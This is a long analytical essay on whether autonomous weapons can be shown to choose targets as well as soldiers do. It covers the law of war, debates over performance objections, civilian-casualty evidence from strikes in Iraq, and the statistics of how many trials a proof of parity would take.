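# Can it be shown that autonomous weapons choose targets as well as soldiers do?

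## What a claim of equal performance says and why it matters

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued about these weapons since at least 2013, when a coalition of human rights groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Much of the argument is about mistakes. Opponents expect machines to kill civilians, surrendering soldiers and friendly troops more often than human soldiers do, while defenders expect them to do so less often, at least eventually.

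Both sides compare the weapon with soldiers, so the claim in dispute is parity. A weapon has reached parity when it makes wrongful attacks no more often than humans doing the same task in the same conditions. A wrongful attack is an attack on a person or object that the law of war protects, or on the attacker's own side. A weapon that sometimes kills the wrong people can still be at parity, because soldiers sometimes do too.

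The definition of an autonomous weapon used here is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Other bodies make this distinction differently, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that the term has no settled meaning. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, arguably fits the Pentagon's definition. The Altius, a newer drone from the US company Anduril, can fly a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. The same aircraft can therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on the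 orders of the force that uses it. If an operator vetoed the bad shots, a good record is weak evidence of how well the machine chooses targets by itself.

### The law an attacker must follow

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, binds the people who plan and launch an attack, whatever weapon they use. The debate is mostly about three of its duties, all set out in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

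Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep, but nobody may attack him once he lays down his rifle and raises his hands. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, for instance by carrying ammunition to the front line.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a lone sniper is firing from the roof of a crowded apartment block. The sniper is a lawful target, but a bomb that would bring down the building and kill dozens of residents is very hard to justify.

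The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible, in their choice of weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. For example, a commander who wants to destroy a bridge must wait until the market traffic has gone home if nothing would be lost by waiting. Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, both at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, apply this duty to autonomous weapons in *Beyond the Ban*. They argue that if these weapons complied with the law better than soldiers in some situation, a state that owned them would be legally obliged to use them there. Trabucco and Heller are among the main defenders of the view that machines could do better than soldiers.

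Parity, as defined above, covers distinction and friendly fire but not proportionality. A weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter could still destroy a whole block to kill one sniper. Even a complete proof of parity would not show that a weapon complies with the law on proportionality.

### Contingent and in-principle objections

A contingent objection to autonomous weapons depends on facts that could change. "They kill too many civilians" is one, because a better machine might not. An in-principle objection would stand however well the machine performed. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), collects several of these. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a human. The philosopher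 Alex Leveringhaus would oppose even a technically perfect robot that fully obeyed the law of war. Heller rejects such views but concedes that they cannot be rebutted, because one either accepts their premises or does not. Data on error rates are irrelevant to these objections, since the people who hold them already grant, for the sake of argument, that the error rate is low.

Many people hold objections of both kinds at once. In a report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that machines would probably never tell lawful from unlawful targets reliably. Better machines could prove that prediction wrong. It also argued that delegating a life-and-death decision to a machine is wrong however much the technology improves, an objection that no test result can address. Human Rights Watch still wants a treaty, and in *Global Treaty Needed to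 Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published in November, days before a review conference of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, it warned that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

Some contingent objections have little to do with error rates. Human Rights Watch answered the suggestion that armies could confine autonomous weapons to deserts or the deep sea by pointing to cluster munitions. Defenders of cluster munitions had also described lawful strikes on isolated desert targets, but armies then used the weapons widely in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Perfect performance in the desert would not answer the worry that armies will use autonomous weapons elsewhere. Heller is most persuaded by a different objection, that weapons that spare soldiers' and civilians' lives may make it easier for states to go to war. Good performance makes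 this objection stronger, although Heller adds that it applies to most weapons of the past century.

Evidence of parity can rebut only the performance objection, the claim that machines attack the wrong people more often than soldiers do. Rebutting it would still matter a great deal. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and firm critic of these weapons, accepts that there would be a strong case for deploying them if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops, whatever other ethical concerns remained.

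### Why machines might do better

The best-known optimist is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose work the US Army partly funded. In 2010 he argued that unmanned systems could behave more ethically on the battlefield than soldiers. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) gives his reasons. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, whereas a soldier who waits may die. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. It feels no fear, anger or frustration, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may explain why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots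 working beside soldiers could also report violations, and their presence might deter some.

These are reasons to expect certain human errors to disappear, but we can't infer from them how often a machine would make other kinds of error. A robot holds fire when in doubt only if somebody has set it up to do so, and a commander who is short of robots may not want that. The point about self-preservation also applies to a drone with a remote pilot, who is in no danger either, though Arkin notes that abuses happen with those drones as well.

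Arkin's own claims were modest. The laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation, and Arkin called the work "baby-steps". Arkin thought a robot might outperform soldiers under narrow, well-defined conditions, but "not soon and not easily", with target recognition among the unsolved problems, and supported a moratorium in the meantime. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020), Arkin was more confident that machines would eventually do better, but still held that armies should not use the weapons until a humanitarian benefit has been demonstrated, and that states should ban the technology if it cannot reduce civilian casualties.

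Heller argues that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Trabucco and Heller describe real soldiers as short of sleep, overheated, deafened, rushed and afraid, and often doing two things at once. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24 percent of American casualties and for 27 of the 35 US tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed. They also cite experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns.

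They then work through two scenarios. In the first, a civilian truck carrying building supplies is in an area where enemy forces operate. To avoid a wrongful attack, a soldier or machine must recognise that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that its load is building material rather than, say, ammunition. In the second, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in a place from which the enemy has attacked before. The soldier or machine must recognise civilian clothing, notice that there are no fighters' insignia, and tell grass-cutting from trench-digging and sickles from rifles.

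In the grass-cutting case, American soldiers in Afghanistan inferred hostile intent from earlier attacks in the area. They mistook the farmers for men, because the farmers were carrying grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them, and mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one farmer and wounded four, all between six and seventeen years old.

Trabucco and Heller rightly point out that a machine would not see guns because it was carrying one, or expect enemies because it was nervous. But a system designed to weigh past attacks in the area would also expect enemies there, and one trained on few examples of sickles might label them rifles. Trabucco and Heller grant that machines struggle with recognition in dense cities and have worse judgement than humans. They call it an empirical question whether machines do better than soldiers, find that nobody has compared the two systematically,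 and propose doing so task by task. They conclude only that machines will probably do better "in some combat situations".

### Reading intention

The main reply to the optimists is that telling a fighter from a civilian often means working out what a person intends. Human Rights Watch argues that this depends on reading tone of voice, facial expression and body language in context, which people can do because they can identify with others. It also argues that emotion protects civilians, because soldiers are generally reluctant to kill and may refuse an order to fire on their own people. Arkin considers a machine's lack of emotion an advantage. Both can be right, since fear causes some wrongful killings and pity prevents others. Only evidence could show which effect is larger.

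Heller answers that a person's legal status as a target mostly depends on outward signs. A uniform is visible. A soldier surrenders through a recognisable act, such as raising both hands or waving a white flag, and a private wish to surrender gives no protection. A civilian who fires at troops is a target whatever the motive. Much of deciding who may lawfully be attacked is therefore recognising objects and actions. To show that machines are good at this, Heller cites a system that sorts photographs of consumer goods about as well as people do, and a security scanner that identifies certain weapon types with nearly 95 percent certainty. Those conditions are very different from a battlefield, where people may be partly hidden, far away, or disguised.

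The hardest case for Heller is one that Human Rights Watch published in 2012. Two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. If the guns look like toys, or the mother shouts a clear word such as "play", Heller expects a machine to do at least as well as a soldier. If the guns look real and her words are unclear, Heller concedes that the soldier would be better at recognizing a game. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, and whether a current system would recognize the game should be tested rather than argued. The concession still matters because it means that equal performance in one encounter doesn't guarantee equal performance in the next.

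### How much is claimed, and what it takes to verify it

Claims of equal performance vary widely in strength. The weakest is that machines match soldiers at one narrow task, such as telling tanks from trucks in open desert by day. A much stronger claim is that they match soldiers across a whole mission. A unit searching a valley road has to find vehicles, work out what they carry, notice when a crew surrenders, and break off the attack when a bus appears. The strongest claim is that machines make fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers across wars of every kind. In a 2013 paper, Arkin mostly defends the narrowest claim. Heller goes furthest in a 2023 article, calling it only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than human soldiers "ever have or ever will".

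A machine can do well at each narrow task and still fail more often over a whole mission. If it gets each of the four steps in the truck scenario right 95 times in 100, with independent errors, it gets all four right only about 81 times in 100, because 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. The same calculation applies to soldiers, so a fair comparison has to cover the whole chain. A machine could be better than soldiers at recognising trucks but worse overall because it is worse at judging what the truck is carrying.

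Trabucco and Heller suggest staying with the narrow claim by letting the weapon attack only categories of target that are lawful beyond question. They think this would essentially guarantee compliance with the principle of distinction. It would do so only if the weapon recognised those categories reliably and armies kept to the limit. The history of cluster munitions is again relevant to the second condition.

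A claim of equal performance also depends on which soldiers the weapon is compared with. Two critics whom Heller cites, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, use a "competent and conscientious human soldier" as the standard. It is easier to match the soldiers an army actually has, including tired and frightened ones. A weapon could match exhausted conscripts but fall well short of a rested professional crew.

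Verifying any of these claims, in the everyday sense, means showing with evidence that it is true. Engineers use "verification and validation" to mean something more specific. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need in the setting where they will use it. A weapon can pass both without anyone comparing it with soldiers. For example, if the specification allows one misidentified vehicle in 20, a weapon that meets it passes verification even if trained crews misidentify only one in 50.

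The performance objection stops applying once machines attack the wrong people no more often than soldiers do. If nobody can show that machines have reached that point, does the objection, in practice, become permanent?

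## Defining the error and finding out whether one occurred

Showing that autonomous weapons choose targets as well as soldiers do requires counting wrongful attacks by both in the same way, and there is no agreed method for doing this. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, Bo (2025) points out that states and developers don't agree on what "accuracy" means for an autonomous weapon or how much error to tolerate. Bo finds no settled answer to whether a weapon becomes unlawfully indiscriminate when it is wrong 50 percent of the time, or 70 percent.

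### What counts as one error

Counting errors requires a unit, which could be a person labelled, a shot or a strike. Khan and Gopal (2017) reported in *The Uncounted*, an investigation for *The New York Times Magazine*, that aircraft bombed an electrical substation in Mosul, Iraq, in April 2015 and killed at least 18 civilians. That is one error if the unit is the strike and at least 18 if it is the person. Deaths per shot would be a poor measure, because an infantryman who fires long bursts would look more careful than a drone that fires once at each target.

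Deciding which events count as errors is just as hard. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood (2025) imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker can drop a bomb that kills everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone would kill the soldiers and also three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The bomb would kill all the civilians without misidentifying anyone, because it does not identify people at all.

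Wood argues that the attacker must prefer the drone, because the target in both cases is the command centre and the drone does less harm. One can dispute this, since the drone aims at the cleaners individually. Either way, a weapon could fail a test of parity with soldiers and still spare lives, so a useful test would measure misidentifications and civilian deaths separately.

The law protects an enemy who is too badly wounded to fight, but only if the attacker should have recognised this. Wood notes that infantry clearing a trench can look and listen before they fire but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. If testers counted only breaches of the law, a weapon with poor sensors could score better than one with good sensors because it detected less. It is fairer to count every attack on a soldier who was in fact unable to fight, whether or not anyone was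 to blame.

Honest mistakes about civilians should also be counted the same way for soldiers and machines. Bo cites research on medical errors which found that people tolerated mistakes by AI less than mistakes by humans. Excusing a soldier's reasonable mistakes but not a machine's would build that double standard into the count.

A weapon that never fires makes no wrongful attacks, so testers must also count the targets it misses. They must compare it with soldiers inside the same operating envelope, meaning the places, conditions, target types and time limits for which an armed force has approved the weapon. They should choose those soldiers before seeing any results, because otherwise a developer whose weapon did worse than one unit could look for a weaker unit.

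### False positives, missed targets and precision

The false positive rate is the share of protected people or objects that a system labels as targets. The miss rate is the share of real targets that it fails to label. Precision is the share of those it labels as targets that really are targets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, gives the formula

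precision = TP / (TP + FP)

where TP (true positives) is the number of real targets that the system labels as targets, and FP (false positives) is the number of protected people or objects that it labels as targets. The guide recommends precision where a false alarm does the most harm. Where a miss does the most harm, it recommends recall, the share of real targets that the system finds.

Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants and the rest are civilians. It correctly flags 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians, which makes 90 combatants and 99 civilians. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are combatants, is therefore 90/189, or 48 percent, even though it classifies 99 percent of civilians correctly.

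If instead only 10 of the 10,000 are combatants, the same system flags 9 of them and about 100 civilians, and its precision falls to about 8 percent. Precision falls because there are far fewer combatants to find, even though the system is just as good at telling them from civilians. The same happens to soldiers' precision, so comparing the two is fair only if both see the same mix of people.

On its own, "90 percent accurate" could refer to any of several quantities. In the table, each system finds 90 of the 100 combatants in the original crowd.

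| What "90 percent accurate" could mean | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|
| 90% of the people it flags are combatants | 10 |
| It finds 90% of combatants (and, in this example, mislabels 1% of civilians) | 99 |
| It is right about 90% of all 10,000 people | 990 |

The last meaning is the least informative. A system that called everyone a civilian would be right about 99 percent of this crowd and would find no combatants. The second meaning by itself doesn't show how much danger civilians face, since a system that finds 90 percent of combatants can have any false positive rate. Journalists reported a figure of about 90 percent for Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes people as targets, and readers need to know which of these meanings it had.

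### One weapon, many error rates

Even a well-defined error rate holds only for particular conditions. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that recognises 99 percent of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it met 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it would attack 99 armoured vehicles and one bus. If it met 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, it would attack about ten of each.

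Trumbull would deal with this by limiting how commanders use the drone. They could send it out at night, when buses are usually empty, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. The drone would be no better at recognising buses, but it would meet few of them and hardly ever one with children on board. Parity in tests under those limits would not be evidence of parity during the morning school run.

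Trumbull uses the example to discuss how much uncertainty an attacker may accept. The law requires a reasonable, good-faith judgment based on the information the attacker had or should have had, not certainty. It also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and not to attack when they are in doubt about whether a person or object is civilian. These rules contain no percentages. Trumbull finds the risk to one bus in ten hard to accept for the sake of an armoured vehicle, but thinks the same drone could be lawful under the night-time limits. A lawyer could therefore approve the attack without knowing whether soldiers would have mistaken one bus in ten or one in a thousand, so legal approval is not evidence that the drone chooses targets as well as soldiers do.

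*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, argues more generally that reliability is not a single quantity. A rifle, for example, jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radio emissions to destroy radars, can work exactly as designed and still hit a civilian radar if someone fires it where there is one. On this view, reliability has to be assessed for a given task and a given user. The article also argues that we can't directly compare a machine's reliability with a human's, and should instead compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones.

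This is a good argument against a single score, but weapons could still be given a separate score for each task and set of conditions, and a narrow claim of parity needs only one of those scores. Comparing teams is also worthwhile, but it doesn't measure the weapon alone, since a careful crew can give a poor weapon a good record. Bo adds that the crew's contribution is hard to separate from the weapon's, because human and machine errors often cause one another. For example, an engineer may mislabel training images, and an operator may then trust the system that learned from them.

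### Finding out what the target really was

All these rates depend on ground truth, meaning what the target really was, established independently of the weapon. When the target is a person, ground truth is often missing. Wood, who defends autonomous weapons, accepts that when there is no fighting, it is practically impossible for soldiers and machines alike to tell fighters without uniforms from civilians. In a civil war, fighters and civilians may carry the same guns. Some ways of taking part in the fighting, such as acting as a lookout or directing mortar fire by mobile phone, may also look ordinary.

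Wood suggests that a weapon could treat everyone as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence otherwise, such as a person aiming a rifle at friendly troops. That would probably prevent many wrongful attacks, but it wouldn't help testers score the weapon. If the weapon ignores a man talking on his phone, they may never find out whether he was a civilian or a mortar spotter.

In a test on recorded images, the "right answer" is often a label that an analyst chose, in which case the score measures agreement with the analyst. If analysts got one label in ten wrong, a perfect machine would score 90 percent, and a machine that copied their mistakes would score 100. In an example from Bo, a targeting system may treat frequent changes of phone number as one sign that a person is a combatant. If the analysts made the same mistaken assumption, testing the system against their labels could not reveal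 the mistake.

Investigators can sometimes establish the truth after a strike by visiting the site and finding out who died, but they rarely do. In September 2015 the US-led coalition fighting the Islamic State (ISIS) bombed two buildings in Mosul and posted a video describing them as a car-bomb factory. Khan and Gopal found that the buildings were the homes of Basim Razzo, an account manager, and his brother. The bombing killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew.

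This strike was planned in advance. In an interview with Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, Khan and Gopal said that the coalition had filmed the homes from drones beforehand, and they called it the "best case scenario" for getting a target right. Within six weeks, an internal assessment judged that the strike had probably killed civilians. The coalition still left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman blamed on "an administrative oversight". Anyone using the official figures during that time would have counted the strike as a success.

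### How often strikes chosen by people kill civilians

Khan and Gopal also tried to find out how common such cases were. They chose three places in northern Iraq that ISIS had held: the centre of Shura, a small town; the centre of Qaiyara, a larger one; and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites there that airstrikes had hit under ISIS rule. They went from house to house, used satellite images to look for sites they had missed, and excluded damage from ground fighting and demolitions. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS. They then checked each reported death with health officials, local administrators or security forces.

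The Iraqi air force had bombed these places too, so Khan and Gopal asked coalition analysts to compare the sites with the coalition's strike log. The analysts classed 30 as probable coalition strikes, because the log recorded a strike within 50 metres of each. Six of the 30 had killed civilians, at least 21 people in total. Khan and Gopal suspected that the log was incomplete. For example, the nearest logged strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but a coalition video showed a direct hit on the plant. When they included every site within 600 metres of a logged strike, they had 65 strikes, of which 15 had killed civilians, at least 54 people in total.

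On either count, about one strike in five killed a civilian. The coalition reported civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

Thirty strikes is a small sample. If we treat it as a random one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent, though even 8 percent is some 12 times the official rate. The official rate also covers the whole of Iraq, presumably including strikes in open country, while the survey covered built-up areas. Even there the rate varied a lot. In central Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, while Shura had largely emptied before most of the bombing.

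Khan and Gopal believe that, if anything, they undercounted. They left out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the power to call them in. They told Airwars that the coalition had unusually good informants in the area, and that families of ISIS members had fled or were in camps, so the count omits any children those families had lost. They could also have overcounted, because ISIS could have removed traces of a real target before the reporters arrived.

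The one in five strikes that killed civilians were not all misidentifications. In about a third of them, the coalition seems to have hit a real ISIS target with civilians nearby, which the law sometimes allows. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target. That suggests, very roughly, that one strike in ten killed civilians where there was nothing to attack. Some of these cases are hard to classify. Near Qaiyara's rail yard, an informant correctly reported the position of an ISIS mortar under some trees, but ISIS had moved it by the time the aircraft came, and the bombing killed five members of a family.

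Bo asks how anyone can compare machine errors with human errors when there are no statistics on the human ones. In Iraq, the result would depend on which estimate of human error was used. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in one strike out of 20, its rate would be about eight times the coalition's official rate for human targeting, but only a quarter of the rate found by the survey.

### Why nobody can score proportionality

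Even complete knowledge of the facts would not settle whether an attack was disproportionate, because someone still has to judge whether the civilian harm was excessive, and experts disagree about that. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how consistently people make this judgment in *Unreliable protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts on law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public, and asked how many civilian casualties would be legitimate in each.

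The experts disagreed, and so did the officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the team had hoped that experts would say how many civilian deaths a given military value would justify, "but they couldn't". A tester therefore has no correct answer to compare with a machine's decisions. The tester could check whether those decisions fall within the range of expert opinion, but that test becomes easier to pass as disagreement widens.

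Part of the judgment can still be measured. Before an attack, a planner or a machine can forecast how many civilians the attack will kill, and investigators can later compare that forecast with the number killed. Autonomous weapons make such forecasts harder. Trumbull describes one that searches 100 square miles for a tank over 24 hours. It may find the tank in an empty field or on a busy street, and the commander who launches the weapon can't know which.

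### Why equipment is easier than people

The main reply to these difficulties is that many autonomous weapons don't target people. Wood says that most of those in use or development are meant to destroy tanks, aircraft, missiles, ships and other equipment, and that telling these from civilian objects is largely a matter of object recognition. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, notes that under water and in air defence, weapons will rarely encounter civilians or can easily identify them. A tank is a military object by its nature, so nobody has to know what its crew intends to decide whether it is a lawful kind of target.

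This makes parity much easier to measure. Testers can put real tanks, tractors and buses on a range and know what each one is. They can show the same vehicles to soldiers, from the same distance and for the same length of time, which gives them the human error rate that the Iraq records lack. After a real attack, investigators can often tell from a wreck whether it was a tank or a bus.

Weapons can still misidentify equipment. Wood accepts that anti-tank weapons that respond to sound or ground vibration may attack farm or construction machinery, and that anti-radiation missiles may hit civilian radars. Wood also says that speed and electronic identification separate military aircraft from airliners, but the crew of the USS Vincennes confused the two. But investigators can recognise such mistakes afterwards and count them.

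Some equipment is as hard to classify as people are. Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, casualties and assault troops, so correctly recognising a van may not establish whether it is a lawful target. A bridge or a phone mast may be a military objective one day and not the next. But some facts about people are easy to check. On a test range, actors can wear uniforms, drop their weapons and raise their hands, and the testers will know who was surrendering. Wood says machines can already recognise such signals reliably. Such a trial could compare machines with soldiers, although a staged surrender is more orderly than one under fire.

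Testers cannot run such a trial for the man on his phone. An actor can play a mortar spotter or a civilian calling home, but if the two look the same, the weapon cannot tell them apart, and in a real war the testers would not know which the man was either. Testers can measure whether a weapon chooses targets as well as soldiers do if it attacks only tanks, warships or military radars, but there is currently no reliable count of the errors that either soldiers or weapons make when picking out fighters among civilians.

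## How many engagements a proof would take

Even if testers agree on what counts as an error and know which vehicles on their range are tanks and which are buses, they still have to decide how many times a weapon must encounter a bus without attacking it before they can conclude that it rarely attacks buses. In the calculations below, a trial is one encounter with a person or object that the law protects, and an error is an attack on that person or object. Counting missed targets would take separate trials.

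### What a clean record shows

Imagine a weapon that makes an error with probability p in each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that the weapon gets through n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5 percent, a clean record would be surprising for a weapon with that error rate, and statisticians treat the rate as ruled out with 95 percent confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves open:

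upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean trials, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes 2,995. If the weapon makes an error or two, the testers need more trials to support the same conclusion.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
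|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Testers who planned 299 trials and saw one error could conclude only that the rate is below about 1.6 percent. Carrying on to trial 473 and using the next column would weaken the test, because a weapon that really errs 1 percent of the time would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. Testers therefore have to fix the number of trials and the number of errors they will accept before they start.

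Good weapons can also fail a test that allows no errors. One with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Its developer may want to repeat the test, but retries also raise a bad weapon's chance of passing. A weapon with a 1 percent error rate has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

All these numbers are for one set of conditions. If an armed force wants to use a weapon by day and night, in clear weather and rain, and in desert, farmland and towns, there are 12 combinations, and ruling out a 1 percent error rate in each takes 3,588 error-free trials in total. Real battlefields vary in many more ways. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, warn that the range of situations an autonomous system can face is too large to test exhaustively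 and too complex for the usual statistical methods to guarantee that a sample covers it.

### Comparing the machine with soldiers

A low error rate isn't parity if soldiers' error rate is lower still. Testers therefore have to estimate the soldiers' rate as well, which takes more trials. If soldiers err with probability h and the machine with probability m, the number of trials that each side needs is approximately

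n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [h(1 − h) + m(1 − m)] / (h − m)²

The 1.645 sets a 5 percent risk of calling the machine better when it isn't. The 0.842 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If soldiers err in 2 percent of trials and the machine in 1 percent, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295, the denominator is 0.0001, and n is about 1,800.

| Soldiers' error rate | Machine's error rate | Trials needed on each side |
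|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 340 |
| 2% | 1% | about 1,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 18,500 |
| 2% | 1.8% | about 57,600 |

In the first three rows the machine makes half as many errors as the soldiers, but the trial needs more engagements as errors become rarer, because testers need enough errors to compare. In the last row errors are fairly common, but the two error rates are so close that only a huge trial could show a difference.

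A computer can get through 18,500 recorded scenes quickly, but a crew that judged 20 realistic encounters a day would need about two and a half years to judge that many. The same crew would need 90 days for 1,800 trials.

Whether a comparison is practical thus depends on how often soldiers err, which nobody knows. In the Iraqi towns that Khan and Gopal surveyed, roughly one strike in ten killed civilians where there was no military target. If soldiers erred that often in trials, a few hundred trials would be enough to show that a machine erred half as often. But a drone may encounter thousands of civilians for every person it attacks, so a tolerable error rate per encounter might be one in 100,000, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 300,000 trials without an error.

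### Allowing the machine to be slightly worse

No number of trials can show that two error rates are exactly equal. As the rates get closer, the number of trials needed to tell them apart grows without limit. Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, so they use a non-inferiority test. For weapons, researchers would use such a test to try to rule out that the machine is worse than soldiers by more than a margin chosen in advance.

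Replacing (h − m) in the formula with (h − m + margin) gives the number of trials this test needs. If soldiers and machine both err 2 percent of the time and the margin is one percentage point, each side needs about 2,400 trials. Halving the margin raises that to about 9,700. If the machine's true error rate is only 1 percent, about 460 trials per side can show that it is not worse by more than one point. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock mention allowing a margin as one way to reduce the amount of testing, if there were a consensus that slightly worse performance was acceptable.

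Allowing a margin means a machine can pass and still be worse than soldiers. With a margin of one percentage point, it could make up to 100 more wrongful attacks than soldiers would in 10,000 encounters with protected people. The margin also has to suit the human error rate. If soldiers err 0.2 percent of the time, a machine could err nearly 1.2 percent of the time, almost six times as often, and still be within a one-point margin.

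Statistics cannot determine how many extra deaths are acceptable. A defence ministry or a legislature should set that margin, publicly and before the trials, because a developer has an interest in making it generous.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers in other fields ran into this problem long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. They calculated that waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

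Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that for an observer with no prior opinion who has watched software run for T hours without failing, the probability of its surviving another t hours is T/(T + t). The software therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again, so to give even odds of a billion hours without failure, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, yet states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

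Kalra and Paddock applied the clean-record formula to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that driverless cars do no worse would take about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that cars with a 20 percent lower death rate are safer, with the same 5 percent risk and 80 percent chance of success as above, would take 11 billion miles, and 215 billion if the rate were only 5 percent lower. Even these figures depend on treating the human death rate as known exactly, which no one testing weapons can do.

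Critics have attacked the choice of fleet. Kalra and Paddock say it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, which the RAND fleet would need 400 years to cover. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, calculates that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need 14 years. The objection is fair, and driverless cars have built up much longer safety records since 2016. But a fleet that large would already be in public use, and armies could gather evidence about weapons on that scale only by fighting with them.

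Much of this pessimism doesn't apply to parity with soldiers, though. Soldiers make mistakes far more often than once in a billion hours, so matching them is a much lower standard than the one for flight computers. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

Many weapons also make few decisions to attack. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion standard would take about 1.3 years instead of a million. They doubted that this would help much in practice, partly because testers have to work out whether each answer is correct. For a weapon, they would have to establish what was really happening in every scene.

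### One program in thousands of weapons

The calculations so far assume independent trials, but real trials often aren't independent. Suppose testers run 30 scenes 100 times each, which gives 3,000 results. If the program always responds to a given scene the same way, those results amount to only 30 independent trials. A record with no errors would then rule out error rates above 9.5 percent, instead of above 0.1 percent.

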